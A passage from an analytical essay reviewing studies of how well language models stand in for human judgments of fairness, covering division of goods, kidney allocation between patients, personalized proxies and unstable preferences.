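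All four of Schröder and colleagues' models are old by the standards of late 2026. Current ones may well detect a changed word that GPT-4o-mini missed, so somebody should repeat the experiment. But newer models are not necessarily closer to people overall. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* describes a large study in which the training that turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant made it worse at imitating people, and more so with each new generation.

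### Good enough for averages?

Researchers who favour model raters reasonably reply that they often need only the average response. According to Schröder and colleagues, Dillion and colleagues acknowledged that a model averages over the differences between individuals, and suggested using it to pilot scenarios and make preliminary predictions. An average is also easier to predict than one person's response, because individual quirks cancel out.

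*Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) suggests that a model can track a group's average rating better than a typical member can. A model judge and 16 human experts gave scores from 1 to 5. The model's scores correlated at 0.715 with the experts' average, while two experts' scores correlated with each other at only 0.158 on average. Comparing these figures directly overstates the model's advantage, because the first measures agreement with an average and the second measures agreement with a single person. If two experts typically correlate at 0.158, one expert should correlate at about 0.34 with the average of the other 15, which is about half the model's correlation.

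A model's ratings can correlate highly with people's and still differ from them. If people rate three plans 1, 2 and 3 and a model rates them 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is perfect, but every rating is two points too high. On one dimension in the managerial study, the correlation was 0.70 even though the model's average score was 3.50 and the experts' was 4.59.

Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes the same problem on a larger scale. Matthew Grizzard's team compared ratings of 60 situations by GPT-4o and an older OpenAI model with the average ratings of 940 people. The correlations were high, but the models' ratings differed clearly from people's in 52 of the situations. The models tended to rate bad actions as worse than people did, and good and neutral ones as better. One model used nine different scores and the other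 used 16, while the human averages took 57 values.

The exaggeration may be harmless when a proxy rater compares two plans, because only the order of their ratings matters. The clumping is more worrying, because the model may be missing differences that people clearly see.

A model's rating can match the average human rating and still hide disagreement among people. In one scenario from *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, smugglers will kill a company's employees unless one of them is handed over. On a scale from 1 (not at all moral) to 7 (very moral), 29.7% of people gave the handover a 1, and 33% gave it a 5, 6 or 7. ChatGPT gave it a 2 and Claude Sonnet a 3. Either rating may be fairly close to the average, but neither shows that a third of people found the handover more moral than not. The models could also differ where people mostly agreed. About 60% of people gave doing nothing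 a 1, as did ChatGPT, but Sonnet gave it a 4.

Schröder and colleagues cite an argument by Harding and colleagues that a researcher would have to check a model's answers against human data anyway, and could then just use the human data. That does not seem to follow for a test like SEED-SET's. Checking 200 comparisons with people could justify relying on a model for 5,000 more, which would save a great deal of work, but only if the 5,000 resemble the 200. The reworded scenarios give reason to be careful about what counts as a resemblance.

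### How 90% agreement can hide a coin flip

Suppose an evaluator tests a proxy rater on 100 comparisons. In 80 of them the choice is easy, and 95% of people pick the same plan. The other 20 are contested, with people split 60 to 40. The rater agrees with the majority in all 80 easy comparisons but in only half of the contested ones, the same rate expected from flipping a coin.

| | 80 easy comparisons | 20 contested comparisons | Overall |
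|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy rater | 80 match the majority | 10 match the majority | 90% |
| Typical person | 76 match the majority | 12 match the majority | 88% |

The rater's overall agreement was 90%, slightly above a typical person's 88%, but it did worse than a typical person on the contested cases, where knowing what people would choose mattered most. Overall agreement can't reveal this weakness, because a rater that missed ten of the easy comparisons and sided with the majority in all 20 contested ones would also score 90%.

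The overall figure depends on the mix of easy and contested comparisons as well as on the rater. The coin-flipping rater would score 75% if half of the comparisons were contested and 50% if all of them were, as might nearly happen in a test about who should get a scarce kidney. Because of how SEED-SET picks its comparisons, they probably include more hard cases than comparisons of randomly chosen plans would.

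Some ways of calculating agreement exclude contested cases. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, three people labelled each item, and items without a majority label did not count towards the agreement rate. This is sensible if the aim is to compare a model with the majority, but the rate then does not cover the items on which people were most divided.

A mismatch on a contested case can also be a minor error. *InterSocialBench* (2026), a set of 210 household scenarios for companion robots, records which actions people find appropriate as well as which they would choose first. When someone is upset but trying to work, a robot might offer comfort or stay quietly nearby, and a person who prefers one may be content with the other. A rater that picks the second-best acceptable action has made a much smaller mistake than one that picks an action nobody wanted, but a forced choice between "1" and "2"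 counts each as one disagreement.

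## Where do models and people disagree about fair shares and scarce treatment?

Researchers have compared how models and people decide how to divide a few goods and which of two patients should get a scarce treatment. Fairness matters in both kinds of question, and no formula settles the answer. Models mostly agree with people when one answer is clearly better. They differ when two reasonable considerations conflict, and the direction of the difference can depend on how the researcher asks the question.

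### Dividing goods from scratch

Hosseini and Khanna took ten division problems from a 2007 questionnaire study by Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe. They asked four models from 2024 for the fairest division, 100 times per problem, and compared the models' answers with those of the original respondents. In one problem, 32.6% of people proposed the only division that gave everybody the same payoff. GPT-4o proposed it once in 100 answers, and the other three models never did.

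The table covers all ten problems. It shows the percentage of answers that met each standard, and one answer can meet several.

| Who answered | As equal as possible | Envy-free | Best for the worst-off | Largest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30.7 | 43.8 | 34.4 | 12.4 |
| GPT-4o | 8.5 | 40.9 | 33.3 | 24.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.7 | 51.1 | 24.1 | 17.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.9 | 38.6 | 14.4 | 16.8 |
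| Llama 3 70B | 6.5 | 25.8 | 13.6 | 36.2 |

GPT-4o met the standards for envy and for the worst-off about as often as people did. But people achieved equality more than three times as often as any model, and every model reached the largest total more often than people did. Rates in different columns aren't comparable, because some standards are much easier to meet by chance. One problem, for example, has 28 envy-free divisions but only one equal division.

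Another problem includes 5 units of money, which can go to anyone. Three people value the goods as follows:

| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Second person | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Third person | 50 | 5 | 45 |

If the first person gets good 1, the second good 2 and the third good 3, the payoffs are 45, 40 and 45. Giving the money to the second person brings everyone to 45, and 55.1% of people proposed this. The third person, who values good 1 at 50, still envies the first. Giving the money to the third person instead removes the envy, and 12.7% of people preferred that. GPT-4o proposed the equal division in 8% of its answers and never proposed the envy-free one. In 76% of its answers, it proposed a division that was efficient, meaning that nobody could gain without somebody else losing, but neither equal nor envy-free.

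The reason may be that the models, judging by their explanations, tend to hand out goods one at a time to people who value them highly. In the earlier example with two people and three goods, this gives the first person goods 1 and 3 and the second person good 2, which is the division with the largest total. The equal division gives each person their second-favourite good and throws the remaining good away, so giving each good to the person who values it most would not produce it. Hosseini and Khanna also found plain mistakes, such as wrong comparisons between two values. A model may therefore fail to propose an equal division because it can't find one, not because it rates it as unfair.

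### Choosing from a menu

Hosseini and Khanna gave the models four or five possible divisions for each of five problems and asked them to pick the fairest. Most of the options were the ones people had proposed most often.

When choosing from a menu, GPT-4o picked the equal division in more than 60% of its answers to every problem. In the problem where it had come up with that division only once in 100 attempts, it now picked it more than 80% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed in the same way. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B did not, and chose the equal division in under 2% and under 1% of their answers overall. Gemini most often chose the division with the largest total in all five problems.

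In one of the five, the two-person example, GPT-4o and Claude usually chose equality, although the envy-free option would have left both people better off. When Hosseini and Khanna offered only unequal divisions, these two models mostly picked the least unequal one. But in one such menu, Gemini picked payoffs of 92, 45 and 20 in 93 of 100 answers, although the least unequal option had a gap of only 20 between the best-off and the worst-off.

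A proxy rater also chooses from options it is given, so the menu results are a better guide to its behaviour than the divisions a model constructs itself. The two kinds of result would also lead to different choices of rater. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro were almost the same on equality when they constructed a division (8.5% and 7.9%), but nearly opposite when they chose one from a menu.

However, the menu results don't show that GPT-4o agrees with people. Herreiner and Puppe's respondents made up their own divisions, so there are no human figures for the menu. If people choosing from the same list still favoured equality about a third of the time, GPT-4o's 80% would be nearly 50 points too high, and further from the human figure than its original 1%. But people, like GPT-4o, may favour equality more often when the arithmetic is done for them. It would be cheap to test this by giving people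 the same menu.

### Telling a model which fairness to care about

A proxy rater needs to apply the user's idea of fairness, even when the model tends to favour a different one. Hosseini and Khanna tested this by telling each model that it cared about a particular notion of fairness, then asking it to divide the goods. When the notion was equality, GPT-4o succeeded in about 17% of answers and the other models hardly ever did. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on envy-freeness and on favouring the worst-off, but succeeded less than half the time.

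These discouraging figures come from the harder task of constructing a division. A model that can't find the equal division might still recognise it in a list. The main experiments tested assigned values and menus separately, but a proxy rater has to handle both together.

Using the word "fair" in a prompt may itself contribute to the disagreement. In *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro thousands of division problems with up to ten people. They measured what the models' divisions sacrificed when the prompt asked simply for fairness, but did not compare the models with people. Theirs is the only work on division described here that comes from outside Hosseini's group.

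One of their measures was *envy-freeness up to one good*, a weakened form of envy-freeness. A division meets it if each person's envy of anyone else would disappear once a single good was removed from the other's share. In the two-person example, the division with the largest total passes. The second person values their own share at 40 and the first person's two goods at 60, but without good 1 the first person's share is worth only 25 to them. A division that fails scores below 100%. A score of 35% means that somebody values their own share at only 35% of another person's, even after the best good is removed from the other person's share.

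| Who divided the goods | Share of the largest possible total | Envy-freeness up to one good |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 35% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 36% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 94% | 17% |
| Standard algorithm | 86% | 100% |

The algorithm in the last row picks the division with the largest product of payoffs. It gave up six to eight points more of the total than the models did, but met the envy standard completely. The models' divisions therefore left a lot of envy for a small gain in the total. The models had to answer without written reasoning, which may have pushed them towards giving each good to the person who valued it most. They left less envy when Cookson and colleagues used real problems from Spliddit, a website that helps people divide goods.

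Cookson and colleagues then asked the models to meet the envy standard, using one prompt that described it as a criterion of fairness and another that stated the same condition as a mathematical puzzle, without mentioning fairness or goods. With the fairness prompt, the models' choices left less envy than before but still moved towards the largest total as the two aims conflicted more. With the puzzle, GPT-4o and Gemini kept to the standard even as the conflict grew. Claude continued to favour the total with both prompts.

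Cookson and colleagues conclude that models follow a fairness criterion best when it is given as a mathematical objective without the word "fairness", which brings in the model's own prior notion. Claude is an exception to this advice, and users can't follow it if their values can't be written as mathematics. An evaluator can still ask which plan "leaves fewer rural customers without power" instead of which is "fairer", if that is what the user means.

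### Would you accept this share?

GPT-4o and the other models in these experiments are old. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to a rerun on a recent model. It gave the same questions to 150 people and to models including GPT-5.6-Terra. One important difference is that participants judged their own share instead of dividing goods among others, as in the earlier experiments.

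In a typical question, the participant is one of four pirates who have found ten items. The participant values the whole treasure at $236 and receives a trophy and a jacket worth $73. That is more than a quarter of the total ($59), so the share is *proportional*. The participant then says whether the share is acceptable. In other versions, the participant learns what the other pirates got, or says whether they would like to swap with one of them.

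Han and colleagues ran each model 150 times, giving each run the same ten questions in the same order as one of the human participants. The table shows how often the models and participants accepted shares that were proportional, or that fell slightly short of proportional but met one of two looser standards.

| Who judged | Saw only their own share | Saw everyone's share |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 86% |
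| DeepSeek-70B | 77% | 73% |
| Phi-4-14B | 36% | 69% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 33% | 19% |

People were fairly easy to satisfy, and seeing the other shares made little difference. GPT-5.6-Terra rejected most shares, and rejected more when it was shown a bundle it would have chosen instead. Models and people ranked the standards in the same order, with envy-free divisions at the top, but the models had a much higher threshold for accepting a share.

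Newer and more capable models did not match people's answers more closely. GPT-5.6-Terra gave the same answer as its human counterpart 61% of the time, compared with 67% for Phi-4-14B, a much smaller model. Models and people agreed most on very small and very large shares, where people also agreed most with one another.

When participants could see how the others valued each share, people made fewer than half of the swaps that would have benefited both sides, while every model made more than 80% of them. Many people also made swaps that helped another pirate at their own expense, which most models never did. A model standing in for a resident might therefore reject a plan the resident would tolerate, and fail to reflect the resident's willingness to give something up for a neighbour.

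Han and colleagues examined the written reasoning of three models and found that the question affected which standard a model applied. When asked whether a share was acceptable, the models usually compared it with a quarter of the total or with the other shares. When asked whether they wanted to swap, they mostly considered their own payoff. A proxy may therefore apply one standard when an evaluator asks "Is this plan acceptable to rural customers?" and another when the evaluator asks "Which of these plans would rural customers choose?"

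These results don't transfer directly to SEED-SET, where the rater compares whole outcomes on a user's behalf. The experiment also left out need and past disadvantage, which are the main reasons for prioritizing rural districts.

### Two patients, one kidney

Models and people disagree in a similar way about which patient should get a kidney. *Who Gets the Kidney?* used 14 pairs of patients who differed in age, alcohol consumption or number of dependants, and nine of the pairs differed in only one of these. When only age or drinking differed, nine models released in 2024 and early 2025 generally agreed with the human majority and chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker.

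The models were less reliable about dependants. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to choose the patient with fewer dependants, unlike most people. But this may not be a stable preference, because describing patient B before patient A changed Claude's choice in 36% of the 14 pairs. Nearly all such reversals across the models occurred when the patients had different numbers of dependants.

A second experiment combined two ages, two drinking habits and two states of health into eight patient profiles and compared every pair. The 289 human participants usually gave age more weight than drinking. Several models gave drinking more weight than age, even though they agreed with people about which age, drinking habit and state of health to favor when each attribute was considered alone.

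Some models chose between patients by a single attribute. Suppose a 30-year-old who had five drinks a day and has skin cancer in remission needs the same kidney as a healthy 70-year-old who had one drink a month. The two DeepSeek models always favoured younger patients, so they would choose the 30-year-old. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B always favoured lighter drinkers, so they would choose the 70-year-old. People also cared about age, but they might choose the older patient when the younger one both drank heavily and had been seriously ill. In the terms of the grid test, the models behaved as if the user had given them a strict order of priorities, although no one had.

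These orders depended on the set-up, so it would be misleading to describe them as the models' values. In the main experiment, each model could see its previous answers. When GPT-4o saw each pair separately, without its earlier answers, it stopped putting drinking first and always chose the younger patient. Gemini 2.0 Flash lost its strict preference for light drinkers when the temperature was either lower or higher than the default. An evaluator who measured GPT-4o's priorities in one long conversation and then gave it a fresh prompt for every pair, as SEED-SET does, could have the order backwards.

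Models matched human choices closely on uncontroversial pairs of patients, where more than 90% of people typically agreed. But on several controversial pairs, most models chose the patient most people had rejected. These models gave more weight to the years of life a transplant would add and the hours the patient could work afterwards, while people cared more about time on the waiting list and obesity.

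### Few second thoughts

Human answers also varied much more than any one model's answers. Across the 14 pairs in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, 17.3% of human answers went against the most common human choice. The share that went against each model's most common choice ranged from 0.2% for Llama 3.3 70B to 6.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

One could object that this compares a crowd with an individual, who might also answer consistently if asked the same question 60 times. The researchers reply that a hospital or agency would probably use one model for all its cases, so the model's answers would replace the whole crowd's. This reply is fair if the model is meant to reproduce the spread of opinion in a population, but not if it represents one person, for whom consistency is usually a good thing.

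Another version of the experiment let participants flip a coin instead of choosing a patient. People used this option across nearly all pairs, but the models almost never did. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it more than the other models, though far less than people. Replacing the coin with "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models. At a temperature of 2, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 chose the coin almost every time, but they also often wrote gibberish.

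### Responsible, but given an equal chance

A more recent study, *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026), found the opposite. It tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and tested seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 19 configurations. The human answers came from an earlier study of whether patients' responsibility for their illness should affect who gets a kidney.

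In the first part, patient A has no history of harmful behaviour, while patient B drank heavily, took drugs, smoked or ate badly, any of which can contribute to kidney failure. Patient A gets the kidney because of this difference. Participants rate patient B's responsibility from 1 (definitely not responsible) to 5 (definitely responsible).

| Patient B's responsibility for | People | Models with reasoning | Models without reasoning |
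|---|---|---|---|
| The behaviour | 4.42 | 4.41 | 4.45 |
| The kidney failure | 3.94 | 3.91 | 3.66 |
| Not getting the kidney | 3.56 | 3.55 | 3.23 |

The 19 configurations averaged 4.43 for the behaviour, almost exactly the human figure. With reasoning, the models also matched people on the other two questions. Both models and people blamed patient B less for not getting the kidney if they had stopped the behaviour after the diagnosis.

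In the second part, participants could give the kidney to either patient or leave the decision to chance. Patient B had now given up the harmful behaviour, was unlikely to relapse, and had the same prospects as patient A. Among people, 67.6% chose patient A, 3.2% chose patient B, and about 29% left the decision to chance. The models left it to chance in 82.6% of trials. Configurations with reasoning chose patient A in 9.4% of trials, and those without reasoning did so in 24.7%.

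The models also rated it more unfair than people did to decide on the basis of patient B's behaviour (5.6 versus 3.9 on a seven-point scale). Their ratings were consistent, since they rated patient B as responsible but rated it unfair to let that responsibility decide who gets treatment.

Two models did not fit the pattern. Llama 4 Scout chose patient A nearly every time and never chose at random. GPT-5.4-mini's answers came closest to people's overall, but it gave the kidney to patient B in about 20% of trials, a choice hardly any people made.

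Hosseini and colleagues report that reasoning widened the gap between models and people. In the seven models they tested both ways, turning it on raised the rate of random choice from 81.5% to 88.0%, and also raised the models' ratings of patient B's responsibility for the illness. But most of the change in choices came from two models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose patient A in 32.8% of trials without reasoning and 1.7% with it, and GPT-5.4-mini in 58.9% and 46.1%. The other five chose patient A in no more than about 5% of trials either way, so their rates had little room to fall. The results do show that reasoning failed to bring the models closer to people.

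What patient B could have known also affected the models' answers much more than people's. When patient B could not easily have found out that the behaviour was dangerous, the models' average rating of responsibility for the kidney failure fell from 5.1 to 2.1 on the seven-point scale, and they chose patient A in 7.5% of trials instead of 24.2%. People's average answers to the same questions changed by at most 0.6 points. The models' answers were almost as lenient when a person or an AI agent had wrongly told patient B that the behaviour was safe.

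### Why one study found no coin flips and the other found little else

The wording of the random option seems to matter little, although one study offered to "flip a coin" and the other to "decide randomly". When Hosseini and colleagues tested different wordings on five of their models, the models chose "decide randomly" in 79.3% of trials, "leave it to chance" in 77.8% and "flip a coin" in 73.5%. They chose "decline to choose" in only 59.1%, so they seem to have chosen the random option because it gave an equal chance rather than to avoid answering.

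Hosseini and colleagues therefore attribute the contrast to how the patients differed in each study. In the earlier study, the patients often differed in age or dependants, which many people accept as grounds for choosing. In the later one, they differed only in past behaviour, and the description ruled out any effect of that behaviour on the transplant's success. Perhaps the models will choose between patients, but not on the basis of blame.

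This is probably part of the answer, but it doesn't explain why the models in *Who Gets the Kidney?* usually chose the lighter drinker instead of a coin flip when the patients differed only in how much they drank. The earlier prompt didn't mention the patients' prospects, so a model could have taken heavy drinking as a sign that the transplant would do less good. The later prompt ruled this out by including a doctor's opinion that both patients would do equally well. If that opinion makes the difference, deleting it should make the newer models choose patient A more often, but nobody seems to have tried this yet.

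The session format also exaggerated the contrast between the two studies, because a long session seems to reinforce whatever a model has been doing. In the later study, a session contained many similar scenarios, along with questions about whether it would be unfair to decide by behaviour. When Hosseini and colleagues asked each question on its own, random choices fell from 83% to 64%. In the earlier study, removing the previous questions had the opposite effect on a few models. Gemini 1.5 Pro then flipped a coin for two of the pairs that differed only in drinking, and DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B did so for one.

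The two studies also used different models, with only Llama 3.3 70B appearing in both, and newer models may favour lotteries more. Running the 2026 models on the original 14 pairs would help show how much of the contrast comes from the change of models.

Hosseini and colleagues examined 279 answers in which a model had rated patient B as highly responsible but still chose at random. In 97% of them, the model acknowledged the responsibility but gave fairness as the reason for disregarding it. The researchers take this as evidence of a stable commitment to equal treatment. The answers are consistent with such a commitment, but the researchers identified the reasons mainly by searching for keywords, and a model's stated reason isn't necessarily what led to its choice. The drop from 83% to 64% also suggests that the commitment is less firm than the explanations imply.

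SEED-SET would have hidden this preference, because its rater has to answer "1" or "2". A model that would choose a lottery if it could would still have to name one of the plans. The program would treat the plans as equally good if the model named each half the time, and the first as better if the model always named it. Neither result captures the view that both patients deserve an equal chance.

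### Is it an error to disagree with the majority?

A model that prefers the lottery is not obviously making a mistake. Philosophers and doctors dispute whether patients should lose priority because of how they have lived, and Hosseini and colleagues say they are describing the difference rather than taking the human side. Equal treatment regardless of blame is a respectable position in medical ethics, and nearly three in ten people in the study also chose the lottery.

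On some points, the models' answers look more careful than people's. People held a patient almost as responsible for kidney failure when nobody in the patient's community knew that smoking could cause it, which seems harsh. The people in these studies were also mainly from Western countries, so their majority view doesn't establish what most people worldwide think. If the goal is to match the judgment people would reach on reflection, the models might come closer than the survey does. But this is untested, because nobody has brought a broader group together to discuss these patients, and reflection could also strengthen the majority's view.

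A proxy rater's job is to represent people, so it fails if it gives an answer most of them would reject, however admirable the answer is. Han and colleagues make a related point: a perfectly fair division often doesn't exist, so when a model applies a stricter standard of fairness, the people it represents lose out each time it turns down a share they would have accepted. This can happen even when the strictness looks cautious. The disagreement can also be hard to notice. A doctor who sees a model agree that a patient is responsible may expect its recommendation to follow from that, when the model has applied a different principle.

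Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different uses of a model. Someone who wants moral advice may be glad to hear an opinion that most people don't share. But when a model stands in for the public, what the public would choose is a factual question, and the model can get it wrong. For a proxy rater, I would therefore count the departure as an error even where the majority may be mistaken.

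Anyone who thinks the majority is wrong can write the lottery into the stated values, where other people can see it and object.

Some of these disagreements are with a minority of people. In the division problem where GPT-4o proposed equality once in 100 answers, about a third of people proposed it, so GPT-4o's error was to underrepresent a common minority answer.

The kidney figures show how an agreement rate can reward the wrong behaviour. A rater that always chose patient A would match a randomly chosen person 67.6% of the time, and one that always chose the lottery would match about 29% of the time. A third rater might reproduce the human split exactly, choosing patient A in 67.6% of its answers, patient B in 3.2% and the lottery in the rest. It would match a randomly chosen person only about 54% of the time, because two answers drawn from the same split often differ. It would therefore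 score lower than the rater that always chose patient A, even though it is the only one of the three whose answers show how divided people are.

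## Can it speak for one person, or for several groups at once?

A proxy rater that always gives the most popular answer misjudges everyone who disagrees with the majority. To stand in for a particular person, it needs information about that person. An evaluator can supply this through a description, examples of the person's past choices, or further training.

The grid prompt relies on a description that the user can read and correct, but it contains only what the user managed to put into words. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that descriptions of a person can contain too little information to predict preferences on a specific task. It also cites a study in which people repeatedly rewrote their instructions to a model without correct answers to check against, and their results did not reliably become more accurate.

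Examples avoid this problem because the person only has to make choices, and the model infers the values behind them. Further training, or *fine-tuning*, adjusts the model so that its answers move closer to the recorded choices. It needs more data, and the evaluator must be able to change the model as well as send it questions.

### Twenty past choices

*Who Gets the Kidney?* tested prompts containing examples of a person's past choices, using data from 132 people. Each had chosen one patient from each of 40 pairs, in which the patients differed in age, drinking and dependants. The researchers put 20 of a person's choices into the prompt and asked eight models to take that person's role and predict the other 20. They also fitted two much simpler programs, a small neural network and a decision tree, to the same 20 choices. A decision tree sorts cases with a series of yes-or-no questions, such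 as whether patient A drinks more than patient B.

| Predictor | Correct without examples | Correct with 20 examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 57.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.9% | 54.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64.2% | 64.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.5% | 64.2% |
| Average of all eight models | 58.6% | 58.4% |
| Decision tree | – | 76.6% |
| Small neural network | – | 82.4% |

Random guessing would get 50%. On average, the examples made no difference to the language models' accuracy, although the choices did contain usable information, since the neural network trained on them predicted 82% of the rest. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained almost six points, far more than any other model, so newer models may be better at using examples, but it still finished 12 points behind the decision tree.

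### Training on everyone's choices

Fine-tuning worked better. The same researchers trained four open models on 30 choices from each of the 132 people, 3,960 in all, and tested them on each person's remaining ten. Qwen-3-14B's accuracy improved the most, from 58.0% to 76.7%. A decision tree fitted to the same pooled choices reached 77.6%, so the language model was no more accurate.

The fine-tuned model learned one pattern that fits the whole group fairly well. Its training data described the patients but not the person choosing, so it has no way to predict different choices for different people. This result therefore doesn't show that the model can represent individuals.

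It is unclear how much personal data would help. The small neural network got 82.4% when fitted to 20 choices by one person and 76.6% when fitted to everyone's choices together, which suggests a gain of about six points. But the decision tree did about equally well both ways, and the two experiments tested different choices. *Moral Change or Noise?* gives some further evidence for personal data. In that study, GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, was fine-tuned on half of the kidney choices made by all participants and made more errors than neural networks trained on each participant separately.

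The fine-tuned models were also poor at predicting when a person would be undecided. *Who Gets the Kidney?* added the option of flipping a coin, which none of the original models used but the fine-tuned ones used fairly often. More than 60% of their coin flips came where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin. Pooling different people's answers probably explains part of this. If a third of people would flip a coin over a given pair, a model with no information about who is answering can't predict which people those are.

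### Choices with reasons attached

Examples may work better when people explain them. He and colleagues had 32 trained annotators compare pairs of chatbot responses for helpfulness or harmlessness, and annotators could answer "neutral". The annotators then watched replays of their own sessions and explained their choices aloud. The researchers gave four models between one and eight of an annotator's past judgments and asked them to predict how that annotator would judge new pairs.

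The best combination was 9.9 percentage points more accurate than a model given no information about the annotator. The annotators' spoken reasons helped most. Records of what they clicked and how long they looked at it were cheaper to collect, but often made the predictions worse.

The 9.9-point gain is the best result from many combinations, each tested with a single random draw of examples, so a typical gain is presumably smaller. The task was also judging text, not dividing scarce goods. Still, the finding suggests why the models learned so little from kidney choices given without explanations. If someone picks a patient who is younger and also drinks less, the choice doesn't show which fact decided it, but one sentence of explanation would. A grid manager who explains eight choices might therefore give a proxy more information than one who makes 20 without explaining them.

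Annotators who often answered "neutral" or disagreed with the consensus were harder to simulate. Yet people with unusual views have the most to gain from a personal proxy, since a generic one already serves people who agree with the majority.

### Twelve travellers

SEED-SET's travel test, described earlier, also used examples, but from 12 people at once. The table compares real travellers who flew between Sydney and Melbourne with the profiles that GPT-4o picked as likely to prefer flying.

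| Average | Real air travellers | Profiles GPT-4o picked |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time | 124.8 | 115.3 |
| Waiting time at the terminal | 46.5 | 86.9 |
| Vehicle cost | 97.6 | 135.2 |
| Cost including time | 113.6 | 152.7 |
| Household income | 41.7 | 63.3 |
| Party size | 1.57 | 1.53 |

Both costs and household income are also more than a third too high. Parashar and colleagues attribute the long waits and high incomes to their simulator, but GPT-4o may also have misinterpreted the examples. For instance, people who drive don't wait at a terminal, so GPT-4o could have taken a long wait as a sign of flying rather than as a drawback.

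The averages can't distinguish between these explanations, because they depend on the simulator and the search as well as on GPT-4o's judgment. In a simpler test without the simulator, the researchers could pair real travellers who flew with others who didn't, excluding the 12 in the prompt, and count how often GPT-4o picks the one who flew. Even a good result would show only that GPT-4o can recognise air travellers in general. Testing whether it can represent one traveller would require several choices by the same person.

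### Preferences that change while someone is asking

All three methods assume that there is a settled preference to convey, and SEED-SET explicitly treats the user's criterion as fixed. But people sometimes answer the same question differently when it is repeated. In the larger experiment in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, participants gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time when the choice was uncontroversial, but only 86% to 88% of the time on three controversial pairs. Of 52 people, 47 changed at least one answer to a repeated question. Haste doesn't seem to be the cause, because people took longer when they departed from their usual answer.

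This limits how closely any proxy can match people's answers. Even one that always gave each person's usual answer would match only about 87% of their answers on those controversial pairs.

The researchers also fitted a separate statistical model to each person's choices on each day. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of possible comparisons, while models of two different people agreed on 73%. On this measure, one person's choices on different days were not much more alike than the choices of two strangers. The fitting accounts for some of the disagreement between a person's own models, but not all of it. When the researchers applied the same method to an artificial participant who followed a fixed rule perfectly, agreement was 89% instead of 100%.

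*Moral Change or Noise?* followed 404 people over three to five sessions and found that they changed their answer to the same case 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case. The researchers grouped participants by how stable their answers were and how stable the rule behind those answers seemed to be. Personal neural networks had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were unstable in both ways than for the 147 who were stable in both. Predictions for the unstable group also usually got worse as participants answered more questions after the networks were trained.

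Whether a proxy should follow a change in a person's judgments depends on what caused it. Some participants relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, which would make their early answers the better guide, or they may have been working out what they really thought, which would favor the later ones. The choices look the same either way, and the researchers conclude that asking people for their reasons is necessary.

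Interviews suggest that people may work out some of their values while comparing cases. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the public about who should get a kidney. Four changed their opinions during the conversation. Six expressed uncertainty about their judgments, and some noted that more information about the patients might change their decisions. A description of their values written before the first comparison would have missed whatever they learned by making comparisons. On the other hand, ten of the 20 used thresholds or other rules that a simple weighted sum can't express, which supports letting people describe their values in words.

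*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) offers a better defence of descriptions. It distinguishes a person's values, such as putting equality before efficiency, from the judgments the person makes by applying them, and cites earlier work arguing that the values are generally stable even when the judgments aren't. If this is right, stated values are a more stable target than a list of choices. A model that applied them consistently might even represent someone better than some of that person's own answers do.

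This is plausible for someone who has thought about the question before. It is less convincing for the interviewees who changed their minds, because they may have been revising their values rather than correcting a mistake. It is also hard to test, since evaluators normally check a proxy against the person's choices.

### Proxies that ask again

If preferences form along the way, it helps to keep the person involved. In the auctions designed by Huang and colleagues, each bidder has a proxy that estimates what every bundle of goods is worth to that bidder. An auction goes as follows:

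1. The proxies send their estimates to the auctioneer.
2. The auctioneer works out who should get which goods, and at what prices.
3. A proxy can ask its bidder what a bundle is worth, or whether the bidder would prefer a different one at those prices.
4. If a bidder isn't satisfied, the proxy revises its estimates and the auction repeats.

Bidders can correct a proxy by reacting to a concrete offer, which is easier than foreseeing every possible bundle. The older method needed about ten exchanges per bidder to reach 75% of the largest possible total value. A language model that also guessed the values of bundles it hadn't asked about needed four, or two when it began with an open question in ordinary language.

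Guesses are less useful for learning exact values, so Huang and colleagues built a hybrid that switches to the older method after ten rounds and gradually gives the guesses less weight. The hybrid got close to the bidder's true values much sooner than the older method, but took about ten more exchanges to learn them exactly.

The bidder's control has limits, because a proxy can also decide that its bidder is satisfied and ask no questions. The results may also overstate how well the proxies work. GPT-4o-mini played both the proxies and the bidders, so a proxy may have guessed well partly because its bidder reasoned in similar ways. Real bidders would be less predictable, and some would bluff.

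*LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that takes less of the person's time. A student fills in a form rating individual courses, then writes one paragraph about the timetable they want. For example, the student might prefer classes close together to get a day off, or need one of two similar courses but not both. The model uses the paragraph to make about 300 comparisons between timetables for the student.

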